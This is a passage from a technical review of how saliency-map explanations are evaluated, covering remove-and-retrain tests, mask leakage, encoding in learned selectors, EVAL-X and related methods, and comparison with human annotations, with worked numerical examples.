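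Making the maps also takes a lot of computation, because ROAR needs one for every training image, while an ordinary deletion test needs them only for test images. Integrated gradients took 25 steps per map, so applying SmoothGrad to it requires 15 × 25 = 375 gradient computations per image, or about 480 million for the ImageNet training set. Some evaluators avoid the repeated training by training one network on randomly masked images and using it for every method.

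### The retrained network is a different network

ROAR evaluates saliency maps of one network by measuring the accuracy of other, retrained networks. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, objected that retraining can make a network attend to parts of the image it had previously ignored, in which case the test no longer concerns the original network. They still used ROAR to evaluate FullGrad, their proposed method, and remarked that nobody yet had a completely rigorous test.

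Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection and argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, they argued, either those pixels were not useful to the network or the same information remains elsewhere in the image.

The first half of that reply is too generous. A fall in accuracy shows that the removed pixels were informative in the dataset, but an accurate network need not have used all the available information. Suppose a network recognises herons by the bird alone, although reeds would also have helped, and a faulty map marks both. Removing both lowers the retrained network's accuracy more than removing only the bird, so the faulty map scores better than a map that marks only the bird.

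Information that remains after the removal causes the opposite error. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that reaches its accuracy using only a feature x1, so a correct map marks x1. When the evaluator removes x1 and retrains, the new model reaches the same accuracy using another feature, x2. ROAR then rejects the correct map because accuracy did not drop.

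Hooker and colleagues answer that many levels of removal should be tested, because accuracy will drop sharply once the last duplicate is removed. This drop appears in their 16-feature data, but a small calculation shows that it can still favour the wrong map. Let x1 and x2 be identical copies of a balanced yes-or-no label, let x3 and x4 be noise, and let the model use only x1. The faithful map ranks x1 first and gives the other three equal scores, so their order is random. A second map wrongly marks x2 as well.

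| Features removed | Random ranking | Faithful map (x1) | Map marking x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 92 | 83 | 50 |
| 3 | 75 | 67 | 50 |

The figures are the expected accuracy after retraining, in per cent. When two features are removed, for instance, the faithful map's ranking also removes x2 one time in three, in which case the retrained model has to guess. The faithful map scores better than a random ranking but clearly worse than the map that marks a feature the model never used.

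For models that explicitly select features and ignore the rest, Hooker and colleagues recommend masking the ignored inputs before retraining. In certain cases with redundant features, they recommend recomputing the map after each retraining. They consider neither step necessary for deep networks, in which every input can contribute to the prediction. But some inputs may still contribute almost nothing, and to mask them, an evaluator would first have to identify them, which is what the saliency map was supposed to do.

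### When the hole reveals the label

During retraining, the new network also learns from the removed regions, a problem called mask leakage. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task in which the label is whether an object lies in the left or right half of the picture. A good map marks the object, which the evaluator then greys out. The retrained network never sees an object, but it can infer the label from the side the grey patch is on. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

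Rong and colleagues separate the leak from the legitimate evidence with an identity from information theory. Let C be the label, M the mask, x′ the altered image, and I the mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side largely determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, which is the information that the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask. The second term is the information in the mask itself. The third is the part of that information that cannot be recovered from the altered image.

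In the left-or-right task, the label carries 1 bit of information. The remaining pixels add nothing, so the first term is 0. The mask fully determines the label, so the second term is 1. With a grey filling the hole is visible, so the third term, which is subtracted, is 0. The total is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling blended in so well that the hole could not be found, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0, as it should be.

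The leak was large on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, as black-and-white patterns with no picture content. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. Another small network identified almost without error which pixels had been filled with the average colour, so the third term of the identity was close to zero.

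Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, makes the missing pixels harder to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four that share an edge with it and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, their values depend on each other, so the method solves for them together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages.

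Rong and colleagues then ranked eight saliency methods under different versions of the test and computed the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important removed first or least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
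| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the average-colour filling, the order of removal could reverse a ranking. Among integrated gradients and its three variants, the SmoothGrad version ranked last when the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the least important pixels were removed first. With the new filling, it ranked first in both cases.

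Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting test Remove and Debias (ROAD). ROAD took 33.3 seconds to evaluate one method on CIFAR-10, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR on the same machine. They also trained over 1,000 networks on the larger photographs of Food 101 and report that the results support the same conclusions.

The evidence for ROAD is mostly agreement between rankings, which is limited evidence. Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement between the two orders might not be desirable, because a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. As the heron example showed, deletion and insertion can disagree even when the filling is perfectly neutral. ROAD's imputation may also work less well for the masks that leak most. Rong and colleagues tested how easily a network could spot imputed pixels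 after removing pixels at random, and a lone missing pixel can be estimated well from its neighbours. A heron-shaped hole would become a smooth patch, and its outline might still be visible.

Cai and colleagues raise the further difficulty that many saliency methods score a pixel relative to a baseline, such as black, that represents its absence. If the test instead replaces the pixel with an average of its neighbours, it evaluates the scores against a change they were not meant to measure.

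### The sign issue

Cai and colleagues attribute much of the basic methods' poor results on ROAR to negative scores. A gradient or integrated gradient can be negative, which means that the pixel counts against the label. ROAR removes pixels from the highest score downwards, so once it has removed 90 per cent of them, only the most negative remain.

Those pixels are often informative. Cai and colleagues show a handwritten 7 whose negative pixels form a 1, and a 9 whose negative pixels form a 4. The original network treated these strokes as evidence for another digit, but a retrained network can learn to classify an image with a leftover 1 as a 7.

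Removal can even make such evidence stronger. Suppose a certain curve of the neck is visible in 80 of 100 crane photographs and 40 of 100 heron photographs. Seeing the curve lowers the probability that the bird is a heron from one half to one third (40/120). The curve therefore gets a positive score in maps for "crane" and a negative score in maps for "heron". ROAR removes it from the cranes and leaves it in the herons, so every bird with a visible curve in the altered dataset is a heron.

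Cai and colleagues state as a theorem that the surviving feature always becomes more informative about the label. Their proof uses an approximation that is accurate only when few images lose the feature, so the claim is too general. If all 100 cranes and only three herons had the curve, its absence would be a good sign of a heron, and removing it from the cranes would destroy that clue. The effect is real, but its size depends on how the classes share their features.

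Pixels that support the correct label can get negative scores, because classifiers convert raw class scores into probabilities that add up to one. For example, a network with two classes might give raw scores of 2 for "heron" and 1 for "crane", which makes the probability of "heron" 0.73. If a long beak adds 0.5 to the heron score and 1 to the crane score, the scores become 2.5 and 2, and the probability of "heron" drops to 0.62. A map of the probability then marks the beak as evidence against a heron, even though the beak raised the heron score.

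The results of Hooker and colleagues support this diagnosis. On Birdsnap, retrained networks reached about 38 per cent accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels, 62.6 per cent with the tenth that integrated gradients ranked highest, and 60.3 per cent with the tenth it ranked lowest. Accuracy was much higher with either end of the ranking than with a random sample, as one would expect if large scores of either sign mark useful pixels.

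Hooker and colleagues also squared the scores of the basic methods before ranking, which is the same as ranking by absolute value. This was enough to move all three methods from worse than random to slightly better than random, but it does not explain the much larger success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

### Keeping pixels and retraining less

Ranking pixels by the size of their scores is the simplest fix, and Cai and colleagues call that version |ROAR|. They prefer to reverse the test with keep and retrain (KEAR), which keeps the highest-scoring pixels, removes the rest and trains a new network, so high accuracy is a good result. KEAR tests whether the marked pixels are useful. ROAR applies a stricter standard, that nothing useful lies outside them, which a network that ignores redundant evidence can never meet.

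Hooker and colleagues tried this reversed test and dismissed it because it barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison was unfair, since ROAR's wide spread came from mixing methods with signed scores and methods whose scores are never negative. The ImageNet figures support this. The three basic methods all have signed scores, and the best and worst of them differ by 3.6 percentage points when the top 90 per cent of pixels are removed and by 3.4 points when only the top 10 per cent are kept.

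To save time, Cai and colleagues also replace retraining with fine-tuning, which trains the existing network a little further. KAFT-C, the test that needs the least computation, keeps the top pixels and fine-tunes only the classification head, the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. The earlier layers are unchanged from the network that the map explains, which partly answers the complaint that ROAR examines a different network.

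They estimate a 100-fold speed-up over KEAR. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and assumes a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the passes through them. In their small experiments, KAFT-C always used 10 passes, while full training took 30 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 80 for CIFAR-10 and 300 for STL10, another set of photographs. The same calculation gives speed-ups of 30 to 300 times for these experiments. Updating a single layer saves further computation, which the estimate doesn't include.

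Freezing the earlier layers brings back some of the distribution shift that retraining was meant to remove. With a random 90 per cent of pixels removed, a ResNet-50 reached 13 per cent accuracy on ImageNet under KAFT-C, while the fully retrained networks of Hooker and colleagues reached 63.5 per cent. The experiments differ in detail, but such a wide gap suggests that the frozen layers handle the altered images badly. The reversed test is also still vulnerable to mask leakage, because a kept region shaped like a heron can reveal the label and raise the score.

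### Can an expected ranking validate a test?

Cai and colleagues expect integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad, because it measures each pixel against a baseline, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, because averaging reduces noise. Part of the argument for KEAR and KAFT-C is that, with 90 per cent of pixels removed, both tests ranked the methods in that order on all three small datasets. ROAR put integrated gradients first on STL10 and last on MNIST, with every method worse than random. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that ROAR distorts its results.

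That inference is circular if the expected order is the only evidence. Theory establishes which properties integrated gradients has, but evaluators need a test to find out whether those properties make it a better guide to real networks. If they choose a test because it favours integrated gradients, the result can't confirm that integrated gradients is best.

In their own larger experiment, Cai and colleagues measured how much more accuracy remained when they kept the important pixels than when they removed them. On a ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 21.5 and SmoothGrad 9.6. On Swin-T, a vision transformer, integrated gradients scored only 3.3 and SmoothGrad 14.4. This time they blamed the method, not the test, because integrated gradients can miss features whose effects cancel. For example, with f = (x1 − x2)² and a baseline of (0, 0), it gives both features a score of zero at (1,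 1), because f is zero everywhere on the straight line between the two points. The explanation is plausible, but Hooker and colleagues could have defended ROAR in the same way, by saying that the methods really were that bad.

The choice of filling may also help integrated gradients. Cai and colleagues fill pixels in their tests with the same baseline they use to compute its maps. A pixel that already has the baseline's colour gets a score of exactly zero, and replacing it changes nothing. As long as enough other pixels have positive scores, integrated gradients therefore leaves such pixels out of its top 10 per cent, while a plain gradient may include them. If the baseline matches the background, this advantage should be largest on handwritten digits, where most of the image is background.

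The sign issue is better support for the new tests, because it explains how ROAR goes wrong without assuming which method is best. A direct check would use data in which the experimenter has planted the evidence, as Zhou and colleagues did, and measure whether the test gives higher scores to the maps that find it.

### A bias towards compact masks

In ROAR, random removal means removing scattered pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) shows how much the results depend on this scattering. It compares scattered removal with removing one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area, on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. Neither mask uses any information about the network. The table gives percentage accuracy after retraining.

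| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 30 | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50 | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 70 | 67.7 | 17.1 |
| 90 | 62.0 | 5.3 |

A network can use neighbouring pixels to work out what is missing from scattered gaps, but not from a solid block. A rectangle that covers 90 per cent of a photograph must also include the centre, where photographers tend to put the bird. The random rectangle would count as an excellent explanation by ROAR's standard. Its 5.3 per cent is close to the 5.2 per cent of the best methods that Hooker and colleagues tested on Birdsnap. The match may be a coincidence, since the datasets and training differ, but those methods were also the ones that seemed to remove whole objects.

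The rectangle undermines Hooker and colleagues' claim that if accuracy falls, the original network very likely used the removed pixels. It also suggests that random pixels are too weak a control for a method that produces compact maps.

Song and colleagues make the point more formally with the data processing inequality, which says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If someone blurs a saliency map without using the image or network again, the blurred map can't contain more information about the network than the original did. A better ROAR score after blurring therefore doesn't come from added information about the network.

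They use an example with two features to prove that such an improvement is possible. X1 and X2 are independent fair coin tosses, and the label equals X1. A third fair coin toss, Z, determines which feature the map scores higher, so the scores are (2, 1) or (1, 2). ROAR removes the higher-scoring feature. Half the time it removes X1 and the label can only be guessed, and half the time X1 remains, so the expected accuracy is 75 per cent. They then replace both scores with their sum, 3, and subtract a tiny amount from the second. The new map contains no information about Z, but ROAR now always removes X1, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the best possible ROAR result.

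The proof shows less than it may seem to, for three reasons. First, the new map wins because the tiny subtraction happens to favour X1, and subtracting from the first score instead would have given the worst possible result. Second, a model that relied on X2 would be useless at predicting the label, whereas evaluators usually explain accurate models. Third, Z represents the choice of explanation method as well as the network, and a map does not become less faithful just because we can no longer tell which method produced it.

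Song and colleagues therefore tested whether blurring improves scores in practice. They smoothed maps from several methods and controls on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and removed 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels. A light Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and replacing each score with the highest in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood improved it in 74. ROAD was no less vulnerable, as the same two changes improved its scores in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons. Some of the differences were small, and results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

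They also measured the total variation of each set of maps, which is low when neighbouring pixels have similar scores. Before any blurring, a linear fit on total variation alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variance in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

Blurring could still make a map more faithful, because the inequality limits how much information a map contains, not how close its scores are to the truth. Averaging several noisy thermometer readings discards information about the individual readings, but the average is usually closer to the real temperature than a single reading. If pixel scores are noisy in the same way, a light blur may improve them, and the map would then deserve a better ROAR score.

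The blurring experiments can't distinguish this from a preference for compact masks, but the random rectangle shows that the preference exists. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR and ROAD scores, rather than abandoning these tests, so that readers can see when the smoothest maps score best. Evaluators could also compare each method with random masks that are as compact as its own, since a method that beats only scattered pixels may do so because of the shape of its masks.

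## Networks trained once to judge masked images

ROAR needs new networks for every saliency method and every level of removal. It takes less compute to train one evaluator network on randomly masked images and use it to score every method's maps. The random masks don't depend on the image, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from a mask's shape. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test of this kind, EVAL-X, to expose a fault in methods that train a neural network to produce the maps.

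### Answers hidden in the choice of pixels

In these methods, a selector network takes an image and returns a mask, so explaining a new image takes a single pass. L2X and INVASE, two popular versions, train the selector together with a predictor network, which receives only the pixels the mask keeps and predicts the label from them. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictor accurate while the selector keeps few pixels.

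The selector has access to the whole image, though, so it can encode the class in its choice of pixels. Suppose half the photographs show herons and half show cranes, and the selector may keep only one pixel. It can learn to recognise the bird, then keep the top-left pixel for a heron and the top-right pixel for a crane, even though both pixels are blue sky. The predictor learns that a pixel on the left means "heron" and is right whenever the selector is. The map shows only a speck of sky, and the predictor's high accuracy seems to confirm that this speck is enough to identify the bird.

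Jethani and colleagues call this encoding the prediction, and they prove that joint training favours it. The best solution keeps at most one pixel per image if the image fully determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as labels, and training penalises every extra pixel. MNIST images have 784 pixels and ten labels, so each label can have its own pixel. L2X reached 96.0 per cent accuracy on MNIST while keeping one pixel per image.

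A jointly trained selector also tends to drop features that determine which other features matter. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. A heart scan is the useful evidence when troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful when troponin is normal. The selector can keep the right scan and leave out troponin, because the predictor can infer the troponin result from the choice of scan.

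### How EVAL-X works

EVAL-X trains its evaluator without any saliency maps:

1. Take a training image x with its label y.
2. Toss a fair coin for each pixel, and replace the pixels that come up tails with a special value that no real pixel has.
3. Adjust the evaluator to raise the log of the probability it gives to y.
4. Repeat with fresh coin tosses until training ends.
5. Mask the test images according to each method's maps and measure the evaluator's accuracy on them.

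Steps 1 to 4 maximise the average of log q(y | m(x, r)), where r is the random mask, m(x, r) is the masked image and q is the evaluator's output. Since r is independent of the image and label, this average splits into one equally weighted term for every possible mask. Each term is highest when q equals p(y | kept pixels), the true probability of the label given the pixels that the mask keeps, so a perfect evaluator would return this probability for any subset of the input.

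If only the top-left pixel is kept, a perfect evaluator returns the share of herons among photographs with that shade of sky in that corner, which is one half. The selector's code can be detected because it gets 50 per cent accuracy with this evaluator but close to 100 with the selector's own predictor.

Jethani and colleagues object that the network retrained in ROAR could learn to read the class from the positions of the pixels a map marks. Their objection applies better to KEAR, which keeps the marked pixels instead of removing them, than to ROAR. If a map marks only one pixel of sky, removing that pixel leaves the whole bird in view, so accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the map a poor score.

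They also propose REAL-X, a method for making saliency maps based on the same idea. Its predictor trains on random masks, as in EVAL-X, and its selector learns to keep a few pixels from which that predictor can predict the label. As a control, they build BASE-X, which trains the two networks jointly but is otherwise the same as REAL-X. The table gives percentage accuracy on MNIST.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
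|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |

L2X fell almost to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, the three joint methods reached at least 73 per cent with their own predictors but only 52 to 54 per cent under EVAL-X, and REAL-X again did better.

REAL-X has an advantage here because its predictor and the evaluator learn from the same objective. As a check that doesn't involve the evaluator, two radiologists looked at the regions each method had selected on 50 X-rays, in random order, and ranked the methods by whether those regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. Their rankings are good evidence that REAL-X's maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

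### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the fault precisely. Let v be the set of inputs that a map selects and a the values of those inputs. Let E_v equal 1 if the method selects exactly the set v for a given image, and 0 otherwise. The map is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label y still depends on E_v once the values are known. For a map that doesn't encode,

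p(y | the method selected v, and x_v = a) = p(y | x_v = a)

For the heron and crane code, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 1/2. A map that always selects the same pixels can't encode, because its choice of pixels carries no information.

The definition also covers the troponin case. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with three fair coin tosses, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. With probability 0.9, the label equals a if c = 1 and b if c = 0. A saliency map selects a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. If we know only that a = 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7. If we also know that the map selected a, the probability rises to 0.9, because the selection reveals that c = 1.

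The table shows how several tests would score this map and three others. The ROAR column gives percentage accuracy after removing the selected inputs and retraining, so lower is better. The EVAL-X column gives the average log probability of the label under a perfect evaluator, so higher is better.

| Inputs selected | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 50 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
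| a if c = 1, otherwise b | 50 | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | 70 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | 70 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR gives the encoding map its best possible score. They prove the same for FRESH, which they describe as a similar test that deletes the selected inputs outright. EVAL-X does better because only maps free of encoding can reach its highest score, a property they also prove and call weak detection. But a map restricted to one input can't reach that score, and among such maps EVAL-X ranks the encoding map highest.

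Strong detection requires every map that encodes to score below every map that doesn't. To achieve this, Puli and colleagues designed STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is the mutual information between E_v and the label, given the selected values, multiplied by a weight that they set to 20. In the coin example, the mutual information is 0.102, so the penalty is 2.04.

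Under strong detection, a map that always selects c now beats one that finds the relevant coin every time, although c alone gives no information about the label. This ranking makes sense for someone who needs a map to reveal everything that influenced it, but less so for someone who wants to know where the evidence lies.

Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X also encodes. They built images from four patches, in which the colour on the left determined whether the upper or lower animal on the right supplied the label. Limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal and omitted the colour on every image. In earlier experiments by Jethani and colleagues, REAL-X had always kept the feature that played the colour's role, but there it could select more features, subject to a penalty.

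Encoding also appeared in a language model's explanations. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews that used one adjective to describe the writer's day and another to describe a film. A second sentence either confirmed the adjectives or said to swap them. The researchers told the model to mark every word it had relied on, but in over 70 per cent of cases it marked the adjective that applied to the film and left out the second sentence.

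### Masks missing from the training

These proofs about EVAL-X assume a perfect evaluator. Jethani and colleagues tested a trained one on artificial data with 11 features, which allow 2^11 = 2,048 masks. They trained a separate model for each mask and compared the resulting scores with EVAL-X's. They report that the trend among methods was the same, and the scores were close. L2X and INVASE swapped third and fourth place in one of the three datasets, but this is a small failure because the two were nearly tied under EVAL-X.

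Images are a much harder case because training can't cover each mask many times, as it does with 11 features. If a fair coin toss decides whether to keep each of 784 pixels, a mask keeps 392 on average and almost always between 350 and 434. A mask that keeps one pixel will never come up in training, so the evaluator has to extrapolate when it scores L2X. L2X's accuracy of 11.4 per cent is what a perfect evaluator should get from a background pixel, but an evaluator that handles unfamiliar masks badly would get about the same. L2X is still clearly encoding, since no single pixel identifies a digit 96 per cent of the time. It is harder to say how much of the fall for INVASE and BASE-X came from encoding and how much from unfamiliar masks.

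If a map has a better average log probability than the full image, that is an easily checked sign of a poor evaluator. The full image contains everything that a masked version does, so no map can score higher than it under a perfect evaluator. Puli and colleagues point to an experiment on retinal photographs in which maps that kept only part of the image scored higher than the full image.

### F-Fidelity

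*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) addresses unfamiliar masks by limiting how much the test removes. Instead of training an evaluator from scratch, it fine-tunes a copy of the network that needs explaining on images with a random share of the input removed, up to a limit β. It uses this one copy for every saliency method. The test removes a random part of the region that a map marks and records the fall in accuracy, which should be large. A second measurement does the same for the unmarked region, where the fall should be small. Neither measurement removes more than β of the whole input.

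Suppose an image has 200 patches, β is 0.1 and a map marks 50 patches. Removing half of the marked region would take out 25 patches, and removing half of the unmarked region would take out 75, so the limit reduces each removal to 20.

The limit matches the test masks to the training masks in size, but not necessarily in arrangement. Twenty patches drawn at random from the whole image would all land in a given 50-patch region less than once in a trillion draws. If the map marks the heron, the test therefore masks far more of the bird than fine-tuning did. A network may still handle such masks, but the limit alone doesn't guarantee it. The limit also makes the test less sensitive when evidence is redundant, because the 30 marked patches that remain may be enough to identify the bird.

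To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to maps from an existing saliency method. They assumed that more noise makes a map worse, which gave them a correct ranking in advance. Across images, text and time series, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures. The ordinary removal test sometimes gave higher scores to completely random maps than to maps that matched the known evidence.

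A known ranking is better evidence than agreement between two tests, which was the main support for ROAD. But the ranking depends on the original maps being good, since noise can't worsen a map that is already no better than random. Noise probably also makes a map more scattered, so a test that merely scored compact masks higher, as Song and colleagues found ROAR does, might recover much of the same ranking.

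Zheng and colleagues also use the test to estimate how much of an input matters. As the marked region grows, the score stays level over certain ranges, whose lengths depend on the size of the true evidence. The estimate requires a faithful saliency method, so it can't help show that a method is faithful.

### Evidence about the data or about the network

EVAL-X normally learns from the dataset's labels, and its training does not involve the network being explained. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that highlighted words can therefore score well even if they are chosen using nothing from the classifier except its verdict. In each film review, they highlighted the words most typical of that verdict in the training data. Accuracy under EVAL-X was 83.7 per cent with ten highlighted words and 92.4 per cent with 100, compared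 with the classifier's 92.5 per cent on full reviews.

Hsia and colleagues count this as undetected encoding. EVAL-X's score is partly defensible, since a word such as "dreadful" is evidence of a bad review. But any two classifiers that predicted the same label would get the same highlights, even if they relied on different words. A high EVAL-X score therefore can't show that a map describes a particular network.

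Puli and colleagues suggest replacing the dataset's labels with the network's outputs when the aim is to explain the network. This helps where the network makes mistakes, but it doesn't separate features that occur together. If a network recognises herons by the bird alone, but herons in the dataset nearly always stand among reeds, an evaluator trained on the network's outputs will learn that reeds usually go with the output "heron" and will give a map of the reeds a good score. With enough training, the evaluator returns the same average output that Chang and colleagues estimated by filling in the masked regions, so it shares their method's weakness.

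F-Fidelity stays closer to the original network, but its fine-tuned copy, like DiET's, may learn to use different evidence from the original even if the two agree on ordinary images. Hsia and colleagues showed that models can agree on ordinary inputs but differ greatly on masked ones. Their wrapper around a text classifier detected masked reviews and changed the output only for those, which raised the comprehensiveness of one set of highlights from 0.18 to 0.89.

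### Training the model to accept masks

A developer can avoid needing a substitute by training the original model on masked inputs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that explanations made after training are hard to trust because nothing in training made them a valid way to probe the model. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model. In the standard training for such models, a special symbol replaces each token (a word or part of one) with probability t, and the model predicts the missing tokens from the rest. The model learns to treat the symbol as missing information, so an evaluator can later use it to remove a token without creating an input unlike those seen in training.

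The probability t can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so training includes texts with almost nothing left, which fair coin tosses would almost never produce. The arrangement of the gaps can still differ from those in training, because a map may pick out one whole phrase while training places gaps at random.

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. They report that it came within roughly 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The model also has a built-in layer of human-readable concepts, so the comparison doesn't show how much masking alone lowers performance.

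This approach can't help with a classifier already trained in the ordinary way. It also doesn't solve the problem of redundant evidence, because a model that is good at filling gaps can infer a missing word from its neighbours.

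## Comparing maps with what people marked

The tests described so far give a network inputs with parts missing. Researchers can instead ask people to mark the object in a photograph and check whether a saliency map marks the same place. The network receives only ordinary photographs, so there are no missing parts to fill, no distribution shift and no evaluator to train. However, the comparison requires annotations and relies on the assumption that the network used what people marked.

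### Pointing and overlap

The simplest score is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The evaluator takes the map for an object that is in the picture and finds its highest-scoring pixel. If that pixel lies on an annotated example of the object, it counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss. For each kind of object,

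accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

and the final score is the average over all kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues widened each annotated region by 15 pixels so that very coarse maps could compete fairly.

Overlap scores use more of the map. The evaluator keeps the pixels that score above some threshold, then divides the area they share with the annotation by the total area the two cover together. This ratio is called intersection over union, or IoU. When the annotation is a box, evaluators usually draw the tightest box around the largest connected region of kept pixels and count the image as correct if the two boxes have an IoU of at least 0.5.

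The two scores can rank two maps of the same photograph differently. Suppose an image of a heron has 36 patches, and an annotator's outline of the bird covers 8 of them. Map A is brightest on the head and has little else above the threshold. Map B covers most of the bird, but its brightest patch is in the reeds.

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest patch | Head | Reeds |
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss |
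| Patches above the threshold | 2 | 10 |
| Of these, patches on the bird | 2 | 7 |
| IoU | 2/8 = 0.25 | 7/11 = 0.64 |

Map A scores higher on the pointing game, and map B scores higher on overlap. The overlap ranking also depends on the threshold. If a lower threshold gives map A 6 patches, all on the bird, and map B 14 patches, 8 of them on the bird, the overlaps become 6/8 = 0.75 and 8/14 = 0.57, and map A scores higher on both measures.

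Zhang and colleagues found a reversal of this kind with two versions of their own method. The plain version traces a label's score back through the network's positive weights. The contrastive version does this for a label and its opposite, such as "elephant" and "not elephant", and subtracts one result from the other. On the GoogleNet network, the contrastive version scored 85.1 per cent in the pointing game on a set of everyday photographs, and the plain version scored 79.3 per cent. When the task was to draw boxes around the main objects in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive version failed on 57.0 per cent of them and the plain version on 38.7 per cent. They attribute the contrastive version's higher failure rate to its usually highlighting only the most distinctive part of an object.

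Neither result shows which version is more faithful. If a network recognises elephants by the trunk, a faithful map marks the trunk and gets a poor overlap score. A faithful map gets a good overlap score only if the network used the whole object and nothing else, while the pointing game only requires the network's strongest evidence to lie somewhere on the object.

### The baseball bat

The assumption fails when a network recognises a car by the road. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives an example with several objects. A network has learned to label photographs "baseball bat". An annotator marks the bat, but the network may recognise the scene from the hitter and the glove.

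There are four possible combinations of network and map:

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the bat | Marks the bat: high score | Marks something else: low score |
| Network uses the hitter and glove | Marks the hitter and glove: low score | May mark the bat: high score |

The score is right in the top row but wrong in the bottom row. A low score could mean that the map is bad, or that a good map has shown that the network uses unexpected parts of the image. A high score could come from a good map of a network that uses the expected parts, or from a map that outlines prominent objects regardless of what the network uses. An unfaithful map in the bottom row could also mark the crowd. Its low score would then be correct, but it would be low because the map differs from what people marked, not because the map misrepresents the network.

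High accuracy on test photographs does not rule out the case in the bottom row. Kim and colleagues point out that datasets often contain accidental associations, so a network can be accurate while relying on the wrong things. Finding such networks is one of the main reasons for making saliency maps. As *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes, the cases in which a map points outside the box may be the most informative.

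A network can also rely on different features in different pictures. In another version of the example, the network relies on the glove when a hitter is present and on the bat when there is none. The annotator's mark is then the right standard for only some photographs, and an average over the dataset mixes these with the rest.

Zhang and colleagues' own examples show how easily this problem goes unnoticed. They list as a typical failure a photograph where the network's attention "falsely focuses" on a faucet because faucets often appear with sinks. If the network had learned to use the faucet as evidence for a sink, the map was correct even though the pointing game counted it as a miss. Elsewhere, the map for "father" concentrates on a child, but they treat that map as accurate and conclude that the network's concept of a father may depend on a child being present.

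Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, state the same difficulty as a small theorem. They study methods that learn to find objects from photographs with labels but no boxes. Suppose each patch is scored by the true probability that a photograph containing it is labelled "duck", and that this is 0.9 for a duck's head, 0.6 for water and 0.5 for a duck's feet. Any threshold low enough to select the head and feet also selects the water. The scores describe the evidence for the label perfectly, but thresholding them can't recover the duck's outline. Choe and colleagues suggest adding photographs of water without ducks and of ducks with visible feet, so that the evidence for the label would match the duck more closely.

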